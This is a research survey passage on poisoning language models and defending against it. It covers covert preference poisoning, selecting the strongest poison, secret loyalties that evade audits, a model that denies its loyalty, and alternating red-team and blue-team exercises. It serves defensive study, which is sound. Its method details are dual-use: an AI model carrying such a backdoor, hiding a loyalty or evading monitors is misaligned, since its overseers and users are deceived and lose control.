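The experiments in the audit used images. When the training data is text, a defender can also have a person or another language model read the examples and judge what they mean. Companies usually adapt a general-purpose language model by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of prompts and answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an attacker can interfere: adding bad examples to the fine-tuning data, editing the model's parameters, publishing a poisoned add-on for other people's models, or uploading data to a service that fine-tunes models for customers. The first and last leave the poison in text that a defender can inspect.

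A filter is attractive because it works before the defender pays for a training run. The cleaned data can then train any number of models, and the training procedure stays the same. Removing poisoned data early also avoids backdoors that survive later safety training, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) gives this as a reason for cleaning the data first.

Word filters can work when the trigger is an odd word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested ONION, which deletes words that a small language model scores as out of place. ONION cleans prompts sent to a trained model, but a training-data filter could use the same principle. The attack made a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model give rude answers when the prompt contained a trigger. When the trigger was the meaningless word "cf", ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 84% to 29%. When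 the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the ASR fell only from 96% to 87%, because no single word was out of place.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents.

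If an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, collecting more clean data gives little protection. A filter helps by forcing the attacker to place more documents, and how many more depends on the share it catches. For example, if an attack needs 250 documents and the filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to place 2,500, which could still be a tiny share of a large dataset.

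### Poison that reads like ordinary text

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against poisoned data with no obvious sign of an attack. The attacker wants a model to favour a particular person, country or religion. The poisoned examples are short answers to ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term or rewriting a sentence, and they don't openly mention the target. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text seems unrelated to it. Subliminal learning had failed to transfer between model families, but this attack worked across them. For example, text written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

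The main tests used four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four student models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2). The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. After fine-tuning, Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted the answers that named the target.

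They gave the defender two levels of knowledge. A basic defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. An oracle defender knows both, as well as which model wrote the data, and has examples of what to look for. The main tests covered these data-level methods:

- The control removes 10% of the examples at random.
- The word-frequency filter removes examples with words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic defender uses ordinary Alpaca answers as the reference. The oracle defender uses a clean version of the same dataset, so any difference in wording comes from the poison.
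- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.1 mini, that reads every example. For the basic defender, it first looks through up to 1,000 examples for suspicious themes. For the oracle defender, it starts with a full description of the attack.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-5.1 mini to rewrite every answer.

This makes six methods, counting the basic and oracle versions separately. Draganov and colleagues tried five more on GPT-4.1 mini only, for a total of eleven, including the random control.

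The filters were also tested on older attacks. The basic word filter and the basic judge caught every example with the trigger word "BadMagick". The oracle judge caught every example in two datasets that use harmless-looking facts to change a model's behaviour, while the oracle word filter caught one dataset and missed the other completely. In another test, a stronger judge that was given the hidden code used in some answers removed all 1,035 answers containing it and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

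### Results for the main defences

The table shows the ASR for poison written by Gemma 3, averaged over the four student models.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 82% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| Random removal | 63% | 82% | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 66% | 80% | 23% | 37% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 61% | 81% | 36% | 34% | 53% |
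| Judge, basic | 72% | 73% | 33% | 36% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 55% | 72% | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 41% | 50% | 16% | 37% | 36% |

The attack still worked after every defence, as the poisoned models named the target more often than models fine-tuned on clean data, which did so in only 0.25% of answers. The filters removed very little of the poisoned data. The oracle judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the word filters flagged about 4% to 5%.

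These results are noisy. Removing a tenth of the data at random should hardly matter, but for OLMo 2 and Stalin the ASR was 2% without a defence and 35% with this random control. The three-point gap between no defence and the oracle judge therefore means little. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect. Its ASR of 36% was a third lower than the 56% with random removal, though Draganov and colleagues call its reductions marginal. For the United Kingdom, paraphrasing was no better than no defence.

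The other five methods also failed in most cases. Four of them, including Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, looked for unusual examples in the representations of a general-purpose text encoder and left ASRs between 30% and 82%. The fifth was an oracle classifier trained on actual poison for all four targets. It lowered the ASR from 65% to 0% for Stalin, but only from 66% to 34% for Catholicism, from 76% to 56% for Reagan and from 46% to 36% for the United Kingdom.

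### What a fully informed defender adds

When an ordinary adaptive attack succeeds, the defender can study it and improve the filter, so the test gives little evidence about whether a better filter is possible. The oracle protocol instead fixes the attack and lets the defender respond with full knowledge of it. If the defender still fails, the attack's success doesn't depend on secrecy, and a defender with the same tools who learned about it from a leak or a published paper would be no better off.

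This test has its own one-sided limit. Let $a$ be the attack, $D$ the set of all possible defences and $T$ the ones the researchers tried. Then

$$\min_{d\in D}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d)\ \le\ \min_{d\in T}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d).$$

For Reagan, paraphrasing gave the lowest average attack success rate in the table, 50%. The best possible defence would do at least as well, and perhaps far better, so testing only a few defences can make an attack look stronger than it is. The classifier's success against the Stalin poison is direct evidence that the poison can leave traces a filter can learn to detect.

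The classifier was also weak. Its accuracy was roughly 30% according to the main text and 40% according to an appendix, while guessing among its five classes (clean data and the four targets) would be right 20% of the time. It recognised the Stalin data best, which probably explains why it stopped only that attack. A more accurate classifier might stop the others too, although a real defender would rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the poison.

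The oracle judge had a different disadvantage, because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model to screen out obvious examples while preparing the poison. The remaining poisoned examples were ones it had, in effect, already passed. This is a fair test of an attacker who knows which judge the defender uses, but a different judge might find more.

### Fully poisoned datasets

Every example in the main tests' datasets was poisoned. This matters most for the filters that look for outliers, because poisoned examples can't stand out when there are no clean ones. Spectral Signatures was also designed to use a network trained on the suspect data, so its failure with a separate text encoder is limited evidence about the original method. These four results are weak evidence of how well the filters would work against a small amount of poison.

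An attacker who controls only a small share of the data would also have less effect. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 and Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000 clean ones. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. A defender with enough trusted examples can therefore weaken Phantom Transfer by diluting the data with them.

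Draganov and colleagues also built a version of the attack with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. They poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples. The attack survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing, but the reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger for favouring Reagan, worked much worse.

The attack's success depended heavily on the target. When Draganov and colleagues tested 30 public figures as targets on the largest Gemma 3 model, the attack success rate rose by at least 20 percentage points for eight of them and didn't rise at all for seven. It rose by at least 20 points for six figures on the middle-sized model and four on the smallest. Larger models were more vulnerable, but an attacker could not be sure of succeeding with a particular person.

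The poison also made the models less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after fine-tuning on clean data from Gemma 3. After fine-tuning on poisoned data from the same source, it averaged 29% over the four targets. Gemma 3 itself scored 43% with clean data and about 17% with poisoned data. A company that routinely measures accuracy after fine-tuning would probably investigate a drop of this size, even if it didn't suspect an attack. Poison written by GPT-4.1 caused much smaller drops.

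### Questioning the finished model

Audits after training gave mixed results. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to test another, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. Another model, used to judge the answers, flagged 100% of the evaluations of models with the ordinary attack, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on models with a trigger, because the auditors had no reason to mention Reagan. The auditors in Anthropic's exercise on hidden objectives faced a similar problem.

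Draganov and colleagues could see nothing suspicious in the poisoned examples, but they didn't formally test whether human readers could spot the poison. They recommend combining data filters with audits and with tools that examine a model's internal activations. Relying on one stage is risky for other attacks too, since Li and colleagues found in experiments that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

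### Rewriting the data

A defender who can't identify the poison can rewrite everything. Halloran and Bhatt proposed open-book benign rewriting (OBBR), which has three steps:

1. For each training example, find the three most similar examples in a trusted collection.
2. Give these to a language model together with the original, and ask it to rephrase the original without any harmful content.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten data.

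Rewriting can remove the trigger, the harmful request or both. If a phrase such as "Current year: 2024" is unrelated to the rest of the prompt, the rewriter may drop it. The trusted examples show the rewriter what safe text on the same subject looks like. A "closed-book" version uses the same instructions without these examples.

Halloran and Bhatt tested five published backdoor attacks that use fixed words or phrases as triggers. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. They fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters and counted how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests that contained the trigger. They also fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 examples without triggers, 2% of them harmful. The table shows averages over the four models.

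| Defence | ASR, five trigger attacks | ASR, harmful examples without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| OBBR | 30.7% | 31.1% |

The trusted examples made the largest difference when there was no trigger. Before any poisoning, the models complied with 13% of the harmful requests, so OBBR prevented much but not all of the damage. With triggers, its advantage over the three other rewriting methods in the study was about 11 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative reduction of 25.7%.

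OBBR increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in one experiment. CleanGen, a defence that checks the model's output during generation, took 34 minutes and had a higher average ASR, at 49%. In a separate test on harmless data, OBBR did not lower the models' average score on seven standard benchmarks.

Halloran and Bhatt also proved that OBBR is more likely than closed-book rewriting to produce benign text. They treat the rewriter as working in one of two hidden states, benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$). If $c^-$ is the context without the trusted examples $b$ and $c^+$ is the context with them, then

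$$\frac{p(B\mid c^+)}{p(M\mid c^+)}=\frac{p(b\mid B)}{p(b\mid M)}\cdot\frac{p(B\mid c^-)}{p(M\mid c^-)}.$$

The proof assumes that the first fraction on the right is greater than 1, and the result follows almost directly from that assumption. The size of the improvement depends on how far the fraction exceeds 1. If the chance of the benign state is 60% without the examples, a value of 2 raises it to 75%, but a value of 1.01 raises it only to 60.2%. The theorem therefore guarantees some improvement, but it isn't a certificate because it gives no upper limit on the ASR.

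All the attacks in these experiments were static. Halloran and Bhatt report no attack designed against OBBR and did not test it on Phantom Transfer. OBBR's rewriter looks for harmful content, but Phantom Transfer's examples contain nothing openly harmful. The closest evidence is the paraphrasing test by Draganov and colleagues, which left an average ASR of 36%. OBBR's trusted examples might change the wording more thoroughly than paraphrasing does, but this would need to be tested.

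### Choosing the strongest poison

Static tests can also understate the danger because researchers usually pick the poisoned examples at random after fixing the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of examples. In *Pick Your Poison* (unrelated to the 2023 paper of the same name), Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) showed that the attack success rate varied from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used, with everything else unchanged.

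Finding the strongest set is hard because measuring a set's strength requires fine-tuning a model on it, and there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from 900. The paper's method, SAILS, uses results from a few hundred fine-tuning runs to train a small model that predicts a set's strength from its text. It then scores hundreds of thousands of sets with little compute, fine-tunes on only the most promising ones, and uses the results to improve its predictions.

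The main tests used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones. The backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive computer command, or comply with harmful requests. The first row gives an average, and each of the other rows gives the result of a search with 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

| How the poison was chosen | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance |
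|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Best random set | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Best set ranked by scores for single examples | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% |

The SAILS figures slightly overstate how well the method performs, because Muhamed and colleagues report the best of several search strategies for each backdoor. But even among random sets, the best did much better than the average, so a researcher who tests only one is likely to underestimate the attack.

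Scores for single examples are less reliable because the examples affect one another during training. In the refusal test, the best set found by adding one example at a time had an attack success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no effect, unlike the concentrated poison that Koh and colleagues used against spam filters. Effective sets covered varied topics, so a filter for duplicates would not remove them.

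According to Muhamed and colleagues, one of these searches takes about 76 hours on a graphics card and costs roughly \$75 to \$150. Nearly all of that time goes to 1,500 runs of about three minutes each. Attacks on larger training sets need not cost much more. A predictor trained on the small runs also selected strong poison for runs with about 900 to 1,000 clean examples, with only about ten large runs used for the final selection. The selected sets reached ASRs of 80%, 69% and 58%, compared with averages of 20%, 29% and 34% for random sets. The attacker also doesn't need access to the model's parameters. With 200 runs through a commercial fine-tuning service, SAILS reached an ASR of 72% on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, while the best random set reached 46%.

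Muhamed and colleagues kept the poison the same and doubled the amount of clean data to dilute it. The attack success rate fell to 0% when every training step used the whole dataset, but it reached 71% in some runs with small random batches, which are more common in practice.

They didn't test SAILS against filters or other active defences, or try to make the poison hard to detect. An attacker could do both by including the defence in every trial run, so that the search favours poison that survives it. Against OBBR, this would take little extra computation. The rewriter in Halloran and Bhatt's experiments always chooses the most probable next word, so it should rewrite the same example the same way each time. An attacker with the same rewriter and trusted collection could rewrite all 900 candidates once and then search among the results. A defender could make this harder by keeping the trusted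 collection secret or adding randomness to the rewriting, and an adaptive test would have to measure how much that helps.

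## Alternating red-team and blue-team development

If an attacker found poison that survives OBBR's rewriting, the defender could change the rewriter, and the attacker could then search again. Published experiments usually stop after one or two such moves. Some researchers now propose longer exchanges, in which a red team's attacks alternate with a blue team's defences.

### Davidson's loop

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026), which Tom Davidson presents as a rough note, describes one way to organise the turns between red and blue teams. Davidson is concerned about future AI systems that can do AI research as well as human experts. Someone might poison such a system to give it a secret loyalty, so that it covertly serves one person or organisation. The system could then pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. The loyalty might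 be active all the time, or only after a trigger such as a password. In a less worrying attack, the attacker plants a password that switches off the model's safety restrictions.

The red team wins if its model avoids detection and then misbehaves in use. Davidson's "Plan A" assumes that the company records all training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for a different one. The loop has six steps:

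1. Build an artificial training set-up that gives the blue team these three protections.
2. Equip the blue team with the best existing data filters and audits, and freeze them.
3. Let the red team look for the most harmful poisoning attack that gets past them. Davidson would start with the password that removes safety restrictions, because it is the easiest to plant.
4. If the red team fails, give it more access until it succeeds. It might insert large amounts of poison at any point in training, test its attacks repeatedly against the frozen defences, or inspect the model's internals partway through training.
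5. Freeze the successful attack and let the blue team improve its methods. If the blue team then wins reliably, return to step 3 with the improved defence.
6. If better methods are not enough, give the blue team a small extra security measure, such as hiding the details of its filter. Once it wins reliably, return to step 3.

Freezing one side at a time makes it easier to see what caused a change in the result. In a hypothetical case, an attack succeeds 80% of the time against the original filter. A better filter lowers this to 40%, and nothing else the blue team tries lowers it further until the company also hides the filter's details, which brings it down to 5%. Davidson wants evidence that any extra measure is necessary and that it helps, since companies would have to pay for it. A careful experimenter would also test the original filter with its details hidden. If the attack succeeded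 only 5% of the time there too, the company wouldn't need the better filter against this attack.

### When nobody tracks the training data

With complete records of its training data, the company can filter all of it before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd. Without them, an attacker who has broken into the company's systems can add poisoned data that never passes through a filter.

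Records don't make the data clean, however. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) illustrate this in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), using the finding that 250 poisoned documents, containing about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would need a thousand times as many tokens, or 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

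Davidson's "Plan B" covers companies that audit their models and prevent swaps but don't track the data. The red team starts in a much stronger position, so he would probably skip step 4 and begin with a more dangerous attack, the password-activated loyalty. More of the work moves to step 6, where the blue team might get more computing power and data than the red team, or permission to retrain the model after the red team has finished. It might also learn which hidden goal to test for. Another option is to count the defence as successful if monitoring stops the model from doing harm, even when nobody detects the poison. The last resort is to track all the data, which turns Plan B into Plan A.

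Retraining after the attack gives the defender the last move, but the defender still doesn't know the password. Davidson suggests planting ten other passwords and then training the model to ignore them, hoping it will then ignore the unknown one too. The defender could also plant a "master password" that overrides the others and include it in every prompt. Both ideas assume that the model will treat the unknown password like the defender's own. A red team would naturally attack that assumption next, for example by teaching the model a password at a different stage of training.

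Davidson expects Plan B to fail eventually and regards it as a temporary measure. He would still give it about 55% of the research effort, compared with 40% for Plan A, because companies may not have built the necessary records if very capable AI arrives within a few years. The remaining 5% would go to the case where companies can't reliably stop an attacker from replacing the model, which would make poisoning unnecessary. He suspects the leading companies are currently in this position.

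### An agenda for secret loyalties

Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and colleagues propose a wider programme in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, distinguishes loyalties by when the model acts on them and what it does. The model may act only when given a particular password, or it may look for opportunities in every conversation. Its actions may be fixed in advance, or it may choose whatever most helps its principal, the person or organisation it serves. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects, with a specific trigger and a fixed action.

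The agenda has five parts:

- Build models with known loyalties of different breadths.
- Test existing defences on them.
- Find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical.
- Protect the monitoring systems, which an attacker could also poison.
- Develop ways to find and remove a loyalty after training.

The fourth part is a response to a finding that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. Kwon and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

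They also discuss a real system with similar behaviour, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended, so the case illustrates such behaviour but does not show that anyone planted it.

### One completed pass

Davidson's note reports no trial of his loop. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, carried out part of the loop once by building an attack and testing existing defences against it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. The training data also included refusals in conversations where the user did not hold such views or the act would benefit a different politician.

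The loyalty activated in about 70% of the conversations designed to set it off. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, giving the auditor different amounts of information. Auditors who didn't know the politician's identity never detected the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician's identity, asking the model directly worked best, succeeding in 17% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model and 10% on the other two.

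Access to the training data helped more. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison with ordinary conversations and had another language model rate 100 random transcripts from each mixture for signs of danger on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poison rate | Poisoned transcripts expected in 100 | Poisoned transcripts rated 5 | Harmless transcripts rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 3 | 2 |
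| 3.125% | About 3 | 1 | 2 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation. But the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless transcripts in every sample, so a clean dataset would probably produce a similar number of alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, investigators would have to check about 20,000 of every million clean transcripts. The flagged transcripts are still a much better place to start than questioning the finished model.

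This result supports Davidson's emphasis on tracking data, but each team acted only once. The poison wasn't designed to evade the monitor, which might have missed data with nothing openly harmful in it, like that of Phantom Transfer. The auditors also had no access to the models' internals, which might have revealed the loyalty.

In July 2026, Apart Research and Formation Research held a weekend hackathon on the agenda and gave participants ready-made models with hidden loyalties. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a post by one participant, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model denied any loyalty when asked directly, but favoured one company when given the same business scenarios with different company names. The post gives no counts for this comparison, and the attackers did not get a chance to respond. MATS, a research training programme, has since advertised places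 for people to build more such models and test defences on them.

### Exercises led by government

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund regular exercises at the leading AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data and run training. Specialist security firms would assume that a break-in had succeeded and try to poison a model. The work is split this way because few people are expert in both kinds of attack.

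Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise, as their precedent. A National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, and they credit it with starting the process that led to US Cyber Command.

The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for AI companies with large federal contracts. The teams would attack copies of the training systems, because poisoning a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that copies may not be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test poison in a language model's first training phase, since later training might remove it.

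Davidson's red team starts with little access and gets more, whereas theirs starts with full access and knowledge of the defences and gradually loses both. If more access always helps, both methods should find the same level of access at which the attack starts to work. But when a red team that starts with little access fails, the defence may be good or the team may be poor. A team that has already succeeded with full access has shown that it can build a working attack, so its later failure is better evidence that the defence works. Davidson's order takes less work when the defence is weak, because the exercise can move on after the first success.

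### The dispute over joint development

The main argument for alternating between red-team and blue-team work is that someone will test a defence's assumptions before a company relies on it. Qi and colleagues published their attack on the latent separability assumption three to four years after the first filters that relied on it. A standing red team might have found the attack sooner. TED's developers improved their detector after newer attacks got past it.

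Taking turns can also show which security measures matter. An ordinary published attack shows that a defence fails, but not whether it would have worked if the defenders had secrecy, complete records or the last move. Davidson argues that companies need to know this early because tamper-proof records of all training data take a long time to build.

Alternating development could be prohibitively expensive for large language models. SAILS needed 1,500 small fine-tuning runs to search for the strongest poison. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. At \$1 million per run, the same search would cost \$1.5 billion for a single turn by one team.

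The loop also depends on the blue team winning "reliably", which Davidson doesn't define. Suppose an attack fails in all $n$ independent training runs. The highest success rate $p$ consistent with this at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Bringing $p$ below 1% takes about 300 runs, and the calculation covers only that one attack. In practice, most turns will have to use small models or short fine-tuning runs, with a few larger ones to check whether the results hold. This may not work for broad loyalties, because a small model may be unable to plan on anyone's behalf.

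Another objection is that other people could use the red team's attacks. When a commenter on *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* called the work "very dual use", one of the agenda's authors agreed. He suggested that researchers create loyal models and publish what they learn from studying them, but not how they made the models. The *LoyalLens* developers, whose project appears to be an entry from the hackathon, similarly released their detection tool but withheld the code for planting a loyalty until the organisers had reviewed it. Banerjee and Aarne would go further by classifying the results of their exercises and sharing only anonymised lessons with the participating companies.

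Withholding the method makes the experiment harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether the red team tried hard enough, or whether a detector learned some accidental feature of the withheld method. Staged disclosure is a compromise in which the red team first gives the complete attack to a few independent researchers and the affected companies, then publishes it once the researchers have repeated the test and the companies have had time to respond. The delay should be longer for a tested method of planting a loyalty in a leading model than for a simple trigger that anyone could invent, which hardly needs protection.

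Repeated rounds can also produce a defence that works against only one red team. In a hypothetical contest, the blue team can choose among three filters, and the red team has two attacks.

| Filter | ASR, attack 1 | ASR, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

If the blue team starts with A, the red team uses attack 2. The blue team switches to B, the red team returns to attack 1, and the blue team goes back to A. Each switch looks like a complete success, but the worst-case ASR is 90% after every one of them. Davidson's loop allows this because it only asks the blue team to beat the latest attack. A better rule is to keep every earlier attack $a_1,\dots,a_t$ and choose the next defence by its worst result against all of them:

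$$d_{t+1}\in\arg\min_{d}\ \max_{s\le t}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a_s,d).$$

The blue team would then choose C as soon as it had seen both attacks. This prevents the cycle but doesn't help against an attack that the red team never thought of. To look for such attacks, the organisers can bring in new attackers for the final test, ideally several unrelated teams, with full knowledge of the defence and at least as much computing power as the original red team. If they succeed and the blue team repairs the defence, another set of newcomers needs to test the repaired version, since the blue team has now seen the final test.

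An attack's success is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, where it means getting the attacker's chosen label, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that researchers often use another language model as the judge, which makes mistakes and may be open to attack. A defence that uses the same model to block bad answers would get a perfect score, because the judge would approve every answer that got through. A defence can also look safe by making the defended model refuse every request.

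Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows both the problem and a partial solution. An automated auditor given all the details of the loyalty got answers that looked loyal in 40% of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but also in 70% of those with the same model before training. Their own test conversations were more informative because they came with matched controls, such as the same kind of request about a different politician. Their narrow definition of the behaviour and their check of the judge against human labels are worth copying in a contest. The judge agreed with the humans on 45 of 50 conversations and reported loyalty where the humans did not in the other five.

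Rando and colleagues similarly recommend narrow, formal problems when the purpose is scientific understanding, but accept vaguer goals for demonstrations of clear and immediate danger. A red team that gets a model to write exploitable code has found a real problem even if nobody can define "harmful" in general. The blue team's task is harder because it has to claim that such behaviour will not occur.

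### Secrecy as a defence

Davidson treats secrecy as an extra resource for the blue team, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for data filters. An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works can't test poison on a copy of it. Their report opens with a fictional attack in which foreign agents break into an AI company, work out how its filters operate, and fill public code collections with poison that passes them. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest having separate teams build different parts of the filter so that no single insider understands all of it. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

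Rando and colleagues accept that hidden and complicated defences have protected users, but they worry that outsiders cannot test these defences properly. They note that in other areas of security, keeping researchers from examining a system has led to serious breaches.

A company can measure how much its defence depends on secrecy by giving one red team the full details and another only what an outsider would know. If the details leak with probability $q$, the expected ASR is

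$$q\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{informed}}+(1-q)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{uninformed}}.$$

Suppose the informed team reaches 85%, the uninformed team reaches 3%, and the chance of a leak, $q$, is 10%. The expected ASR is 11.2%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the leak case. A determined attacker can also raise $q$ by bribing an employee or stealing a password, so the company should plan for 85%. If the informed team had reached only 8%, secrecy would be a useful addition to a defence that already worked. Secrecy is dangerous when a company reports the 3% without running the informed test.

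A random number that controls a filter is easier to keep secret than the filter's design, because the number can change with every training run, while the design may be known to dozens of engineers and take months to replace. In the example with three filters, a trainer could secretly toss a coin to choose between A and B. Even if the attacker had read the code for both filters, either attack would then succeed 45% of the time on average, compared with 60% against filter C. But an attacker who could put both kinds of poison into the same dataset without weakening either would again succeed about 90% of the time, so the red team should test that combination.

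### Training attackers and defenders together

Alternating between attack and defence is already common in work on harmful prompts, where attackers don't tamper with the training data. Developers train one language model to write prompts that get past another model's safety training, use these prompts to improve the second model, and repeat. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead trains both models at the same time. In its system, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and the defender answers it. A third model compares pairs of answers, and both the attacker and the defender learn from its choices.

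An earlier system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender and treats the contest as zero-sum, so one side gains only when the other loses. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. Under zero-sum rules, the attacker can also win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests. AdvGame therefore uses separate models with different goals. Paulus and colleagues report that it made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model harder to attack while preserving or improving its usefulness. They kept the attacker's prompts close to readable text, so the training isn't meant to protect against gibberish.

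AdvGame can play many rounds because the attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and the result is available within seconds. A poisoner, by contrast, has to train a model on the poison before seeing its effect. The blue team can try many detectors on one poisoned model, but measuring the ASR after a change to a data filter or training method usually requires a new training run.

Among poisoning defences, the gradient-matching defence by Geiping and colleagues is the closest to AdvGame, because it trains the model on new poison in every batch without a complete training run for each attempt. This made joint training practical for small images. But it estimates the poison's effect only one training step ahead, so attacking the finished defence still requires a full training run for every victim model.
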